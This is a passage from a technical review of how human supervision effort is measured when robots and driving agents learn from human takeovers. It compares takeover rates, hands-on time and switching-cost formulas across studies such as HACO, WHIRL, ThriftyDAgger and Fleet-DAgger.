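| Steering wheel | 53% | 35.5% | 26% | 80.8% |
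| Gamepad | 71% | 0% | 19% | 92.0% |
| Keyboard | 48% | 13.9% | 37% | 85.7% |

The device matters, and it also affects the measure of effort. PVP's takeover rate was almost twice as high with a keyboard as with a gamepad, although the agents drove about equally well. But switching HACO from the keyboard to the wheel, which the original study used, raises its success rate only to 35.5%, accounting for 22 points of the 69-point gap in success rate between the two papers.

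Some of the rest could be due to the supervisors. With the wheel, HACO's takeover rate was 53% in the new study and 28% in the original. The new supervisors may have kept control longer each time, or the agent may have been worse and needed more help. Counting takeover steps can't distinguish these explanations, and neither paper reports how long takeovers lasted. Li and colleagues found that success fell to 39.7% when their supervisor intervened less often and for longer, which is close to the new result with the wheel. Supervision style could therefore produce a gap of this size, though nobody has shown that it caused this one.

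The software settings also differed. Li and colleagues trained HACO on batches of 1,024 steps. Peng and colleagues used batches of 128 steps, a learning rate three times as high, and a value of 1 instead of 10 for a setting that governs the comparison between human and agent actions. Any of these changes could impair learning, but neither group tested the two configurations side by side.

Chance alone doesn't explain these results well. Peng and colleagues appear to have run HACO only once per device, but all three results were far below 83%, and the three original runs had a standard deviation of only 4 points.

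Another group, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), ran HACO in *HAIM-DRL* with one experienced driver, a steering wheel and the same software framework as the original study. They report 83% test success, 8,369 takeover steps and 30 safety violations, almost the same as the original figures. This suggests HACO can work well under the original conditions.

It is unclear how independent this confirmation is. Their results for another algorithm in MetaDrive and for an unsupervised agent in CARLA are identical to those of Li and colleagues, so they seem to have reused some baseline figures rather than rerun the experiments. The HACO figures differ slightly from the original ones and have their own training curves, so they seem to come from new runs.

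Together, the papers establish that the device is a partial cause and that the software settings and the supervisors are plausible causes. To separate these causes, someone would have to run both configurations with the same supervisors and the same wheel.

### A saving of one minute

Huang and colleagues ran HACO as a comparison for their own method, HAIM-DRL ("human as AI mentor" deep reinforcement learning). HAIM-DRL learns from takeovers in the same way as HACO but adds a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car. The software predicts how the agent's action will affect the speed of the vehicles behind it. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit intervention, but no human is involved, so it does not add to the takeover steps.

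A person with seven years of driving experience supervised the runs. Because the two methods were nearly equal in performance and safety, this is the fairest comparison of effort among these driving studies:

| | HAIM-DRL | HACO |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover steps out of 30,000 | 7,759 (± 462) | 8,369 (± 454) |
| Safety violations in training | 29.8 | 30.1 |
| Test success | 85% | 83% |

HAIM-DRL reduced takeover steps by 610, or 7%. This is about a minute of driving in a session of roughly 65 minutes, and not much larger than the variation between runs.

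The training curves look more favourable to HAIM-DRL. After 20,000 steps, the takeover rate was about 20% for HAIM-DRL and 30% for HACO, a reduction of one-third. At those rates, HAIM-DRL would have saved 1,000 takeover steps over the remaining 10,000 steps, more than it saved in the whole run. It must have needed more help than HACO earlier on, or the gap must have narrowed later. The calculation is only approximate because the curves show averages over episodes, but it shows that a single point on a curve can exaggerate a saving.

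The takeover rate can also rise because the task has become harder. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes training a real vehicle under human supervision. The takeover rate fell between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, then jumped at around 50,000, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. It had fallen again by 60,000 steps, and by 80,000 the vehicle could complete its route without intervention. If the researchers had added the traffic earlier or later, the average rate for the run could have been different even if the final driver was just as good.

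### People and trained policies as supervisors

Human supervision is slow to study and varies between sessions, so researchers often replace the person with a trained policy. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) includes experiments with both kinds of supervisor, so the two can be compared.

The method, PPL, predicts where the car will go over the next ten steps and draws this path on the screen, red if it leads to a collision and green if it is safe. The supervisor decides once per ten-step block whether to take over. When they do, PPL assumes that they would prefer the same correction at the next few predicted positions, so the agent learns from dangerous situations it never entered.

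All the results below come from 10,000-step training runs in MetaDrive. Five students supervised some of the runs. In the others, the supervisor was a policy trained for 20 million steps, which took control for ten steps whenever the predicted path contained a safety violation or the car was too slow.

| Method | Who decides when to intervene | Takeover rate, person | Takeover rate, trained policy | Test success, person | Test success, trained policy |
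|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | Supervisor | 29% | 18% | 76% | 81% |
| PVP | Supervisor | 49% | 25% | 46% | 56% |
| IWR | Supervisor | 52% | 27% | 23% | 33% |
| HACO | Supervisor | 63% | 26% | 11% | 36% |
| ThriftyDAgger | System | 32% | 29% | 45% | 49% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | System | 38% | 32% | 36% | 41% |

When the supervisor decided when to take over, people took over 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as the trained policy. The difference was much smaller when the system decided, so most of the extra human control seems to come from the decision to intervene. The trained policy took over only for predicted violations and slow driving, whereas people could also take over because they disliked how the car was driving. People also began with one or two episodes of manual driving, which could account for 10% to 20% of their 2,900 takeover steps with PPL.

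The choice of supervisor affects how the methods compare. With PVP, IWR and HACO, the supervisor controlled 25% to 27% of steps when it was the trained policy and 49% to 63% when it was a person. A study that used only the trained policy would have found almost no difference in effort between the three methods and underestimated the human control required by about half.

PPL had the lowest takeover rate and the highest test success with both kinds of supervisor. Cai and colleagues report that the whole experiment takes 12 minutes. It would take almost 17 at 10 steps a second, so the simulator must have run faster, and the 2,900 takeover steps correspond to about three and a half minutes of driving rather than nearly five. The person in their filmed session needed only about 1,800 takeover steps.

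The table also shows why takeover rates from runs of different lengths should not be compared. PVP's takeover rate with people was 49% here, but 19% with a gamepad in the 40,000-step run by Peng and colleagues. A short run consists mostly of the early period when the agent drives badly, while a longer one adds thousands of steps that need little help. Those extra steps lower the takeover rate, although the supervisor of the longer run had to watch four times as many steps.

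## Expert corrections in robot learning

On a physical robot, a correction rescues the current attempt and gives the policy an example of how to recover. Robotics papers measure corrections as takeovers per episode, a takeover rate or seconds, and many report large reductions. Some of these reductions happen over the course of training, while others are differences between two methods. Hardly any of the figures include the time people spend preparing the robot and watching it.

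### From takeover to training data

Operators usually correct a robot by teleoperation, moving it remotely with a device such as a joystick, a sensor glove or a small copy of its arm. Suppose a robot is about to hang a mug on a rack but is holding it at the wrong angle. The operator takes control, turns the mug and returns control to the policy, which plans again from the corrected position. The software adds the operator's commands to the training data.

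The handover is awkward because the operator's hand is rarely in the same position as the robot's. If the robot copied the hand's position, it would jump. Ai and colleagues avoid this with motorised control arms that follow the robot while the policy controls it. On their two-armed robot, the software also shifts gradually from the policy's command to the operator's over the first two seconds of a takeover. WHIRL, the system in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, uses a glove to control a robot hand. When the operator presses a foot pedal to take over, the robot hand keeps its current posture and copies only the glove's movements from then on.

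The best-known system of this kind is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It stores corrections twice, once with the robot's general experience and once with the human demonstrations. The learning algorithm draws from both stores, so a corrected step can influence the policy more than an ordinary one. The tasks included precise assembly, fast movements and two-arm coordination. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, and the takeover rate fell towards zero as the policies became reliable.

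A curve that ends near zero shows how little help the robot needs at the end, but the operator's total work depends on the whole curve. If the takeover rate falls in a straight line from 100% to zero, the operator still controls half of all steps. *UniIntervene++* ran HIL-SERL on its own five tasks, and the human controlled 54% of training steps on average, from 39% when moving a ring to 77% when folding a towel. These were different tasks on a different robot, so the result does not contradict the original curves.

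### One episode in five figures

For each episode, Ai and colleagues calculate the number of takeovers, the takeover rate and the takeover duration (hands-on time). They use the formulas given earlier, leaving out takeovers shorter than 15 frames, but for the takeover rate they divide by the number of frames that annotators have assigned to a subtask, such as opening the fridge.

The pooled rate in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* covers the latest five episodes. If the operator controls u steps of an episode that is T steps long, the rate after episode k is

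ρₖ = (uₖ₋₄ + … + uₖ) ÷ (Tₖ₋₄ + … + Tₖ)

A hypothetical episode lasts 20 seconds at 30 frames a second, and every frame is assigned to a subtask. The operator takes over for 90 frames to correct a grasp and for 30 frames to straighten the object. A third takeover, of 10 frames, happens because the operator touches the controls by accident. The robot needed no help in the four previous episodes, which were the same length.

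| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers (15-frame minimum) | First two takeovers only | 2 |
| Takeover rate (15-frame minimum) | 120 ÷ 600 | 20% |
| Takeover duration (15-frame minimum) | 120 ÷ 30 | 4 s |
| Takeover rate, all takeovers | 130 ÷ 600 | 21.7% |
| Takeover rate over five episodes | 130 ÷ 3,000 | 4.3% |

The rolling rate of 4.3% does not show that the robot needed help for more than a fifth of the latest episode. The rate would be the same if the operator had given a 26-frame nudge in each of the five episodes. An operator would experience these two sessions very differently, because the robot needs help in only one episode of the first session but in every episode of the second.

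Rolling rates also lag behind events. If the robot needs no help in the next four episodes, the rate stays at 4.3%. It then drops to zero in the fifth, when the difficult episode leaves the window, even though the robot has not changed. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* therefore also includes the rates of individual episodes, which vary more, in an appendix.

### Four rounds of corrections

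Ai and colleagues start with a policy trained on demonstrations, supervise it for 25 episodes, add the corrections to the training data and retrain it. After four such rounds, the average success rate without help had risen from 25.6% to 93.9% across eight tasks, which ranged from hanging a mug to preparing breakfast bowls. As described earlier, all three takeover measures fell by between 63% and 72% during this training. This is imitation learning, since the policy copies the operator and receives no reward, but the supervision works the same way as in reinforcement learning.

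Two of the eight tasks were simulated. In these, the operator decided when to intervene and when to stop, but a script produced the corrective movement. Takeover duration in these two tasks, which make up a quarter of the average, therefore measures how long the script took.

In the experiment, 100 extra demonstrations raised success by 32.7 percentage points on average, while 100 corrected episodes raised it by 68.3. Corrected episodes also need much less human control. Hanging the mug takes about 23 seconds, so 100 demonstrations take 38 minutes of hands-on time. In a separate study of the same task, operators controlled between 12% and 20% of all steps. At those rates, 100 supervised episodes would need only 5 to 8 minutes of hands-on time, though an operator would still have to be present for all 38 minutes.

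For that separate study, three operators with different levels of experience each supervised three rounds of 25 mug-hanging episodes. Ai and colleagues report cumulative takeover rates, which pool all steps since the start. A cumulative rate falls more slowly than the current one because the difficult first round never drops out. If the rounds were about equally long, the rate for the last two rounds can be worked out from the published figures:

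| Operator | Round 1 | Rounds 1 to 3 pooled | Rounds 2 and 3 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% | 13% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% | 14% |

The second operator's published rate fell by 42%, but the estimate suggests that the rate in the later rounds was 64% below the first round's. The third operator's rate hardly changed by either calculation.

The second operator also began with more than twice the takeover rate of the other two. All three probably started with the same policy, in which case the difference came from the operators or from chance, not from the robot's skill. From the second round on, each operator supervised a policy trained on their own corrections, so the later figures reflect both the operator and the policy. Three people on one task are too few to show how experience affects the rate.

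Working in rounds adds retraining time and requires the operator to come back for every round, and none of these measures include either. For the household tasks, each retraining took about seven hours on eight processors, or 28 hours for four rounds, though nobody has to watch a robot during that time. In the two simulated tasks, four rounds of 25 episodes gave success rates 3.6 and 10 percentage points higher than a single batch of 100. Each of these results comes from repeated tests of one trained policy, so they do not show how much another training run might differ.

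### Lower than another method

The abstract of *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* reports a reduction in intervention burden of "up to 84%". This figure compares two methods at the end of training. WHIRL learns to predict when the operator will take over and steers the policy away from those situations. On a task in which a robot hand pulls open a drawer, its takeover rate over the last five episodes was 1.8%, compared with 11.3% for a version without the prediction model.

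An episode of this task lasts at most 450 steps, or 22.5 seconds, so five episodes contain at most 113 seconds of robot movement. The operator controlled the robot for at most 2 of those seconds with WHIRL and at most 13 without it. The 84% reduction is therefore at most 11 seconds over five episodes, and it does not measure the reduction over the whole run. In a test of the system's components, the complete version briefly did worse early in the drawer task, before the prediction model had enough data.

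One strength of the comparison is that the operator followed a fixed rule, taking over only when the robot was about to leave its permitted area or had lost its grip on the object, and releasing the pedal as soon as the problem was solved. Performance did not suffer either, since WHIRL opened the drawer in 19 of 20 tests and the simpler version in 15. But the comparison used only one training run per method and task, and the single operator knew which method was running. The prediction model also learns that operator's habits, so it might need recalibrating for a more cautious person.

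*UniIntervene++* hands most of the operator's decisions to a learned agent. The agent chooses between three ways of controlling the robot:

- It can leave control with the policy that is being trained.
- It can guide the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration.
- It can run a structured plan for the task, built from simple movements and the estimated positions of the objects.

The structured plan helps when returning the arm to the demonstrated path isn't enough. In one example, the gripper closed without catching the ring. The rule-based system AutoSERL moved the arm back to the path and carried on without the ring, so the attempt would have failed without human intervention. *UniIntervene++* reopened the gripper and tried again.

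The agent must also find out when the policy no longer needs help. It lets the policy act alone at regular intervals and compares the policy's progress with the demonstration. If the policy passes several of these tests in a row, the next ones last longer.

The human takeover rate of 0.77% mentioned earlier compares with 54% for HIL-SERL on the same five tasks, and the average success rate was 90%, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL. The shortest training run, for inserting a USB plug, lasted 29 minutes, and a human controlled 0.96% of the steps, or about 17 seconds. In a HIL-SERL run of the same length, the operator would have been in control for about 15 minutes.

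With so little human control, the human takeover rate indicates little about the robot's progress, and the share of automated help is more informative. As the robot learned to transfer the ring, that share fell from 64% to 9% and the policy's success rate rose from zero to 88%. In tests on two tasks without the structured plan or human help, the policy learned neither task. The 0.77% figure excludes any human work spent preparing the plan and the object recognition.

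In all three projects, a person still had to watch the robot, and none of the papers measures how long they spent watching. With *UniIntervene++*, most human takeovers occurred early in training, but a person could override the robot throughout.

### Work before and between takeovers

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) report the supervision time in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. They adapted PVP, the method from the driving experiments, for a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. One task was to move along a corridor without hitting obstacles or people, and the other was to follow a person from about four metres away. Each training run had 2,000 steps at five steps a second, which is about seven minutes of supervision. Including delays from the hardware and the learning software, each run finished within 15 minutes.

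The robots learned well in this time. The delivery robot passed 90% of its tests with a person walking around it, compared with 45% for a robot that had only imitated about 2,000 steps of human control. But the real-robot results include no count, rate or duration of takeovers, so how much of the seven minutes the operator spent in control is unknown. Peng and colleagues show a reduction in interventions only in simulated driving, where a trained policy acted as the supervisor. The real-robot experiments also needed people to walk in front of the robots, sometimes stopping or appearing suddenly. Neither the takeover figures nor the seven minutes of supervision include these people's time.

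Other kinds of human work are missing from the takeover figures too:

- **Demonstrations.** WHIRL needs 15 to 30 per task. Ai and colleagues recorded 100 for each real task before the first correction. Their household tasks take 83 seconds on average, so the demonstrations for one of them represent about 2.3 hours of continuous human control.
- **Resets.** Somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. With 100 demonstrations and 100 supervised episodes, a real task in Ai and colleagues' study needs 200 set-ups. If each took 30 seconds, that would add 1 hour and 40 minutes.
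- **Labels.** Ai and colleagues' annotators watched the recordings and marked the start and end of every subtask, which the team needed for its analysis. Other systems need a person to judge whether an attempt succeeded.
- **Equipment.** The touch-sensing handles need calibrating with 1,000 readings while nobody touches them and 1,000 while somebody holds them firmly. WHIRL's glove has to be fitted to each operator with three hand postures.
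- **Tests.** The WHIRL team ran 520 test attempts across five tasks and four methods, with an operator at the emergency stop. If every attempt had run to its time limit, this would have taken 4.8 hours. Takeovers were not allowed, so the takeover rate was zero.

Training a robot can take much longer than the time it spends moving. WHIRL's shorter training runs had about 8,000 steps, or less than seven minutes of movement at 20 steps a second. According to *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, each run took hours of real-robot time. The paper does not break these hours down, but resets and pauses probably account for much of the difference. A takeover rate, even if precise, would cover only the minutes of movement.

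### Corrections of unequal value

All these measures weight every second of human control equally. *ROVE* (2026), a study of corrections on a humanoid robot, shows why this is questionable for complex robots. A supervisor watches for failures and pauses the robot. A second person, the operator, then uses a virtual-reality headset and a motion-capture system to match the robot's posture with their own body and take control.

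Even skilled operators often start a takeover by hesitating, pulling the hand back or getting used to the robot's position, partly because they cannot feel what it is touching. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery stage, in which the operator makes progress. Suppose two takeovers last ten seconds each. In one, the operator adapts for two seconds and recovers for eight; in the other, they adapt for seven and recover for three. Counting takeovers or measuring their duration would not distinguish the two, although the first contains almost three times as much useful data.

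The difference matters when a policy copies everything the operator does. *ROVE* tested HG-DAgger, one of the imitation methods from the driving experiments, on wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. On both tasks, the trained policy did worse than the original, and the robot often hesitated as its operators had. *ROVE*'s own method instead estimates which actions lead to progress and favours those. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% with the toaster.

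Ai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about HG-DAgger, which performed best of the four methods they compared. Two differences could explain this. They ran the comparison in simulation, where a script made the corrections without pausing. HG-DAgger also worked with human corrections on their real robots, but there the motorised control arms were already in position when the operator took over. Imitating every correction may work when the corrections are good from the start. RLIF, an earlier method, learns from the fact that a person intervened and does not rely on the corrections themselves, so it can tolerate imperfect ones.

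*ROVE* also tested whether it matters where the recovery stage begins in the data. With other settings equal, success on the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50% when the stage was marked from the start of the takeover instead of the end of adaptation. Each version had 20 attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference between 13 successes and 10. The HG-DAgger results are stronger evidence that poor corrections can do harm.

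*ROVE* also shows how a log can omit human work. The team cuts the pause between the robot's stop and the operator's first command from the recordings, which is sensible for training because nothing useful happens on screen. But two people are busy during the pause, and a takeover duration calculated from the edited recordings would leave out that time.

### What an intervention log must record

In their survey of robot learning, Gao and colleagues call for usable records of observations, action commands and observed outcomes. They also separate an outcome from its cause. If a gripper closes without securing a cup, the log should record a missed grasp. The robot may have misjudged the cup's position, chosen a bad grip or moved too late, and finding out which requires evidence from each part of the system. Similarly, recording that the operator took over does not show why.

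These three kinds of record are enough to reconstruct what the robot did. To reconstruct what supervision cost, a log needs more detail, and the studies above suggest which entries would help:

| Entry | Reason to record it |
|---|---|
| Proposed command, executed command and who or what issued it | Separates human control from automated help, as in *UniIntervene++* |
| Times of the pause, the takeover, the first progress and the release | Keeps the preparation and adaptation that *ROVE* found |
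| Operator and the rule for intervening | Helps to explain differences like those between Ai and colleagues' three operators |
| Reason for the takeover and result of the attempt | Distinguishes a rescue from a matter of preference |
| Start and end of each person's attendance | Gives attended time directly, including the time of assistants |
| Time spent on demonstrations, resets, labels and repairs | Covers the work outside the episodes |

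The log should also include attempts without a takeover. Gao and colleagues warn that although fewer interventions may reduce supervision cost, withholding necessary help can undermine safety or prevent the robot from completing its task. When there is no takeover, only the recorded outcome shows whether the robot managed alone or needed help it did not get.

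## The cost of switching between robot and human control

A takeover takes up more of a person's time than the time spent controlling the robot. The person first has to stop other work, take the controls and find out what the robot is doing, and then return to the interrupted work afterwards. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) combines this switching time and the number of takeover steps in a single formula.

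Their formula comes from interactive imitation learning, where a robot learns by copying what a person does during takeovers. It needs only a record of who was in control at each step, so it also applies to takeovers in reinforcement learning.

### A price for each switch

The formula for the supervisor's burden is

B = L · C + D

C is the number of context switches, counting those to the human and back. D is the number of actions the human takes, which is the same as the number of takeover steps. L is the latency, the number of steps one switch takes. If someone has to stop what they are doing and walk over to a robot, L can be far greater than 1.

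In Hoque and colleagues' example, a supervisor who takes control ten times, for two actions each time, makes 20 switches and has a burden of 20L + 20. A supervisor who takes control twice, for ten actions each time, performs the same number of actions with four switches, so the burden is 4L + 20.

The two supervisors in the 10,000-step log had 1,000 takeover steps each, but A took over 40 times and B only 10 times. Suppose a switch takes 20 steps, or two seconds:

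Supervisor A: 20 × 80 + 1,000 = 2,600 steps

Supervisor B: 20 × 20 + 1,000 = 1,400 steps

A's burden is 86% higher than B's. If switching took no time, their burdens would be equal, as their takeover rates are. With longer switching times, A's burden would approach four times B's, which is the ratio of their takeover counts. L therefore determines which of these two simpler measures is more accurate.

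The formula suits robot-gated supervision best. Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause while control changes hands, so each switch adds time. A and B, however, were already watching, and the car didn't pause for them. They knew most of the situation when they took over, so two seconds may overestimate their switching time. But the formula leaves out the time they spent watching, and even A's 2,600 steps are only about a quarter of the 10,000 that both had to watch.

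*ThriftyDAgger*, written by a largely overlapping group, gives a formula that looks different:

B = C · (L + I)

Here I is the average number of human actions per takeover. The letters C and L have also changed their meaning. C counts only switches from robot to human, and L is the latency of both switches together. With these definitions the results agree:

| | *LazyDAgger* | *ThriftyDAgger* |
|---|---|---|
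| Switches counted | Both directions | Robot to human only |
| Latency L | 20 steps (one switch) | 40 steps (both switches) |
| Supervisor A | 20 × 80 + 1,000 = 2,600 | 40 × (40 + 25) = 2,600 |
| Supervisor B | 20 × 20 + 1,000 = 1,400 | 10 × (40 + 100) = 1,400 |

Putting the 20 steps for a single switch into the second formula gives 1,800 and 1,200 instead. This error halves the switching cost and understates the difference between A and B.

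### Fewer and longer takeovers

LazyDAgger is a method for reducing the number of switches between robot and human control. It builds on SafeDAgger, in which a classifier predicts whether the robot's next action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set threshold. If so, the supervisor takes over. SafeDAgger uses the same prediction to decide when to return control. If the classifier predicts too often that the actions will be close, the robot gets control back after a step or two and soon needs help again.

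LazyDAgger keeps the classifier for requesting help but decides when to return control to the robot by comparing the human's action with the robot's proposal, as in Cai and colleagues' continue-with-human test. It can use a stricter threshold for returning control than for requesting help, which avoids constant switching, much as a thermostat does by turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. LazyDAgger also adds small random changes to the supervisor's actions during training so that the robot gets corrections in a wider range of situations.

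Hoque and colleagues compared the two methods on three walking and running tasks in the simulator MuJoCo. LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches on average, but it sometimes needed more human actions because each takeover lasted longer. They therefore calculated a cutoff latency, L*, above which LazyDAgger has the lower burden:

L* = (extra human actions with LazyDAgger) ÷ (switches saved by LazyDAgger)

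| Task | Supervisor | Reduction in switches | Cutoff latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Trained policy | 79% | 0 steps |
| Walker2D | Trained policy | 56% | 4.3 steps |
| Ant | Trained policy | 46% | 7.6 steps |
| Folding real fabric | Person | 60% | 0.28 steps |

On HalfCheetah, LazyDAgger had the lower burden at any switching latency. On Ant, SafeDAgger would have the lower burden if a switch took less than 7.6 steps. But its robot also performed worse, because the few human actions it requested were not enough to learn from. A cutoff latency like this one doesn't account for how well the robot performs.

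In the MuJoCo runs, the supervisor was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, not a person. It could take over instantly and never had other work to interrupt. The burden in these experiments was calculated from simulated counts and an assumed latency rather than observed.

A person did supervise the fabric task, in which a robot arm had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth. The supervisor chose each movement by clicking and dragging on an image. The robot was no longer learning at this stage, so the experiment measured only help during use. Over ten attempts with each method, SafeDAgger made 53 switches and requested 34 human actions, while LazyDAgger made 21 switches and requested 43 actions. The cutoff is therefore

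L* = (43 − 34) ÷ (53 − 21) = 0.28

LazyDAgger has a lower burden than SafeDAgger if a switch takes more than about a quarter of the time needed to move the cloth once, which seems very likely. It also succeeded in eight of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for SafeDAgger. The "60% higher success rate" in the abstract is a difference of 60 percentage points; the rate was four times as high. LazyDAgger needed about 5 human actions per success and SafeDAgger 17, so it would require less human effort per success even if switching took no time. These ratios are rough because each method had only ten attempts.

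The thresholds in this test were equal, and the software added no random changes to the supervisor's actions. The improvement must therefore have come mainly from checking the human's actual actions before returning control.

Choosing the thresholds can also add to the supervisor's burden. Hoque and colleagues had to repeat an experiment each time they changed a threshold, and they tested nine combinations on each MuJoCo task. These extra runs took no human time because a trained policy acted as supervisor. The paper acknowledges that each would have added to a human supervisor's burden, but the burden of a single run does not include them.

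### Eighty-two takeovers and eighty-four

The comparison in *ThriftyDAgger* shows how much the supervision required can differ even when takeover counts are nearly identical. The method has the robot request help in unfamiliar situations and in familiar ones where it is likely to fail. To detect unfamiliar situations, the software measures how much the actions chosen by five versions of the policy differ. A separate network estimates the chance of completing the task. The user sets a target for how often the robot should request help, and the software adjusts its thresholds to match.

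The main test was a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and places it over a peg. Each method trained for 10,000 steps, with at most 175 per episode. Unlike in MuJoCo, the supervisor was a person, who controlled the robot with a keyboard. The simulator paused until the person pressed a key, so the count of human actions does not measure how long the person needed to think.

The published totals of human actions include 2,687 actions from 30 demonstrations that a human expert recorded before training. Every method in this table started from the same demonstrations. Excluding those 2,687 actions, each method's human and robot actions add up to exactly 10,000.

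| Method | Takeovers | Human actions with demonstrations | Human actions during takeovers | Successful training episodes | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 4,227 | 1,540 | 48 of 73 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 3,683 | 996 | 37 of 67 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 4,392 | 1,705 | 83 of 83 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 6,840 | 4,153 | 76 of 86 | 73% |

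ThriftyDAgger had only two more takeovers than LazyDAgger, but its published total of human actions is 86% higher. It also had about twice as many successful episodes, so it appears to have needed slightly fewer human actions per success (90, compared with 100 for LazyDAgger).

Without the demonstrations, the order is reversed, with ThriftyDAgger needing 55 human actions per success and LazyDAgger 27. The number of demonstrations is fixed, so a method with more successes has fewer demonstration actions per success. Like the recorded driving in the MetaDrive studies, the demonstrations should be counted separately from the takeovers.

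Switching can reverse the order again. With L as the latency of both switches together, the burden per success is

LazyDAgger: (996 + 82L) ÷ 37

ThriftyDAgger: (4,153 + 84L) ÷ 76

ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger have equal burdens per success when L, the combined time to take over and hand back control, is about 25 steps. When L is longer, ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower. At 40 steps, as for supervisors A and B, it is 99 steps per success, compared with 116 for LazyDAgger.

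ThriftyDAgger's total burden is always higher, though. *ThriftyDAgger* describes the burdens as similar when each switch adds a large burden, because the methods have similar numbers of takeovers. But at 40 steps per takeover, ThriftyDAgger's total is 7,513, compared with 4,276, and the gap narrows to 10% only at about 490 steps per takeover, nearly three times the length of the longest possible episode.

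The target that the user sets has the same weakness, because it limits how often the robot hands over control but not how long the human keeps it. In this experiment the target was 1% of steps, but the human controlled 42% of steps. ThriftyDAgger returns control only when the robot's action is close to the human's and the estimated risk is low, so its takeovers lasted 49 steps on average, compared with 12 for LazyDAgger.

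The two counts are similar only when they include failed episodes. The totals of 84 and 82 cover all episodes. The main results cover only successful ones, where ThriftyDAgger had 0.88 takeovers per episode, 40% fewer than LazyDAgger's 1.46. Leaving out failures makes sense when counting actions, since failed episodes usually run to the time limit and inflate the count. But the supervisor has to deal with failed episodes too, and LazyDAgger had 30 of them while ThriftyDAgger had 10.

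The cost per success is also a poor measure of what the robot learned, because the successes in training include human help. A version of ThriftyDAgger without the risk estimate needed 13 human actions per success during training, about a quarter as many as the full version. After training, it succeeded alone in 49% of tests, compared with 73% for the full version. If the aim is a robot that can work unsupervised, the extra human actions may have been worthwhile.

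HG-DAgger succeeded in every training episode and needed 21 human actions per success, so its burden is low by this calculation. But the formula doesn't count the 8,295 steps during which the robot was in control, and the person had to watch those too because HG-DAgger is human-gated.

### Return on human effort

With several robots, the question is also which of them should get help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, study a group of N robots that share one policy and a smaller group of M supervisors, each of whom can help one robot at a time. They measure success by the return on human effort:

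return on human effort = (M ÷ N) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

The total reward covers all robots over the whole run. In the experiments, a robot earned a reward of 1 for each completed task, whether or not it had help. Human time is the number of supervisors helping a robot at each step, added up over all steps. It includes time spent controlling a robot and resetting one that has fallen over or dropped an object. The 1 in the formula prevents division by zero if nobody helps, and the factor M ÷ N adjusts for the numbers of supervisors and robots.

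Suppose 100 robots and 10 supervisors complete 500 tasks with 20,000 steps of human help. The experiments count human time in hundreds of steps, so the return is

(10 ÷ 100) × 500 ÷ (1 + 200) ≈ 0.25

If the robots complete 1,000 tasks with the same help, the return doubles.

Hoque and colleagues tested several ways of assigning 10 supervisors to 100 simulated robots over 10,000 steps. The supervisors were trained policies, as in the MuJoCo experiments. The team's method first resets robots that can't continue, then helps those that are uncertain what to do, then those at risk of failing. Early in training, though, it leaves failed robots waiting, because showing a poor policy what to do is more useful than repeatedly resetting its robot. The method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. In a test with four real robot arms and two people from the research team, its advantage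 was small.

The return on human effort does not count the time supervisors take to switch between robot and human control. Hoque and colleagues state that their supervisors move between robots without delay and always understand the situation perfectly. In a run of 10,000 steps, ten supervisors have 100,000 steps of time in total. If they provide 20,000 steps of help in takeovers of five steps, the minimum length in the main experiment, they switch 8,000 times, once at the start and once at the end of each takeover. If each switch took 20 steps, switching alone would take 160,000 steps, more than they have. With takeovers of 50 steps, it would take 16,000. The return on human effort would be the same in both cases if the same number of tasks were completed.

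The measure also leaves out the time supervisors spend waiting for a request and the demonstrations used to train the first policy. And because it is a ratio, it can be higher even when less work gets done. When Hoque and colleagues varied the number of supervisors on the two walking tasks, 10 supervisors gave the highest return, but 25 or 50 led to more completed tasks, so someone who needs the work done might still prefer 25.

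A higher return also doesn't necessarily mean less effort. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) uses the same measure for supervisors who perform a task in different ways, and reports a return 4.5 times as high as with other methods when two people supervised four robot arms. In its simulated cube-stacking task, the three methods that used human help had returns of 7.84, 2.30 and 1.66. Their average rewards were in the same proportions, at 784, 230 and 166, so the methods evidently used about the same amount of human time and differed in return only because some robots performed better.

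### The assumed length of a takeover

Setting a minimum length for takeovers can limit switching. Hoque and colleagues tried minimums between 1 and 500 steps, and 5 steps gave the highest return on human effort. With a minimum of one step, robots got control back too early, while long minimums kept supervisors with robots that no longer needed them. This simulation had no switching delay, so very short takeovers can be wasteful even without one. If switching took time, the best minimum would presumably be longer.

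In *AURA*, takeovers that are assumed to last longer are less frequent but take more time overall. The figures come from recorded video of 29 pavement scenes and several navigation models that plan a robot's path five times a second. Software requests a takeover if the planned path overlaps an obstacle, or if an image-analysing AI model classifies the path as departing from the intended route.

The table shows the results for one of the models, MBRA. The last two columns include the cost of switching, calculated with the burden formula for switches that take 0.1 seconds and 1 second, respectively.

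| Assumed takeover length | Takeovers per minute | Time under human control | Burden per minute, 0.1 s per switch | Burden per minute, 1 s per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 45 | 15.1% | 18 s | 100 s |
| 1 s | 18 | 30.5% | 22 s | 55 s |
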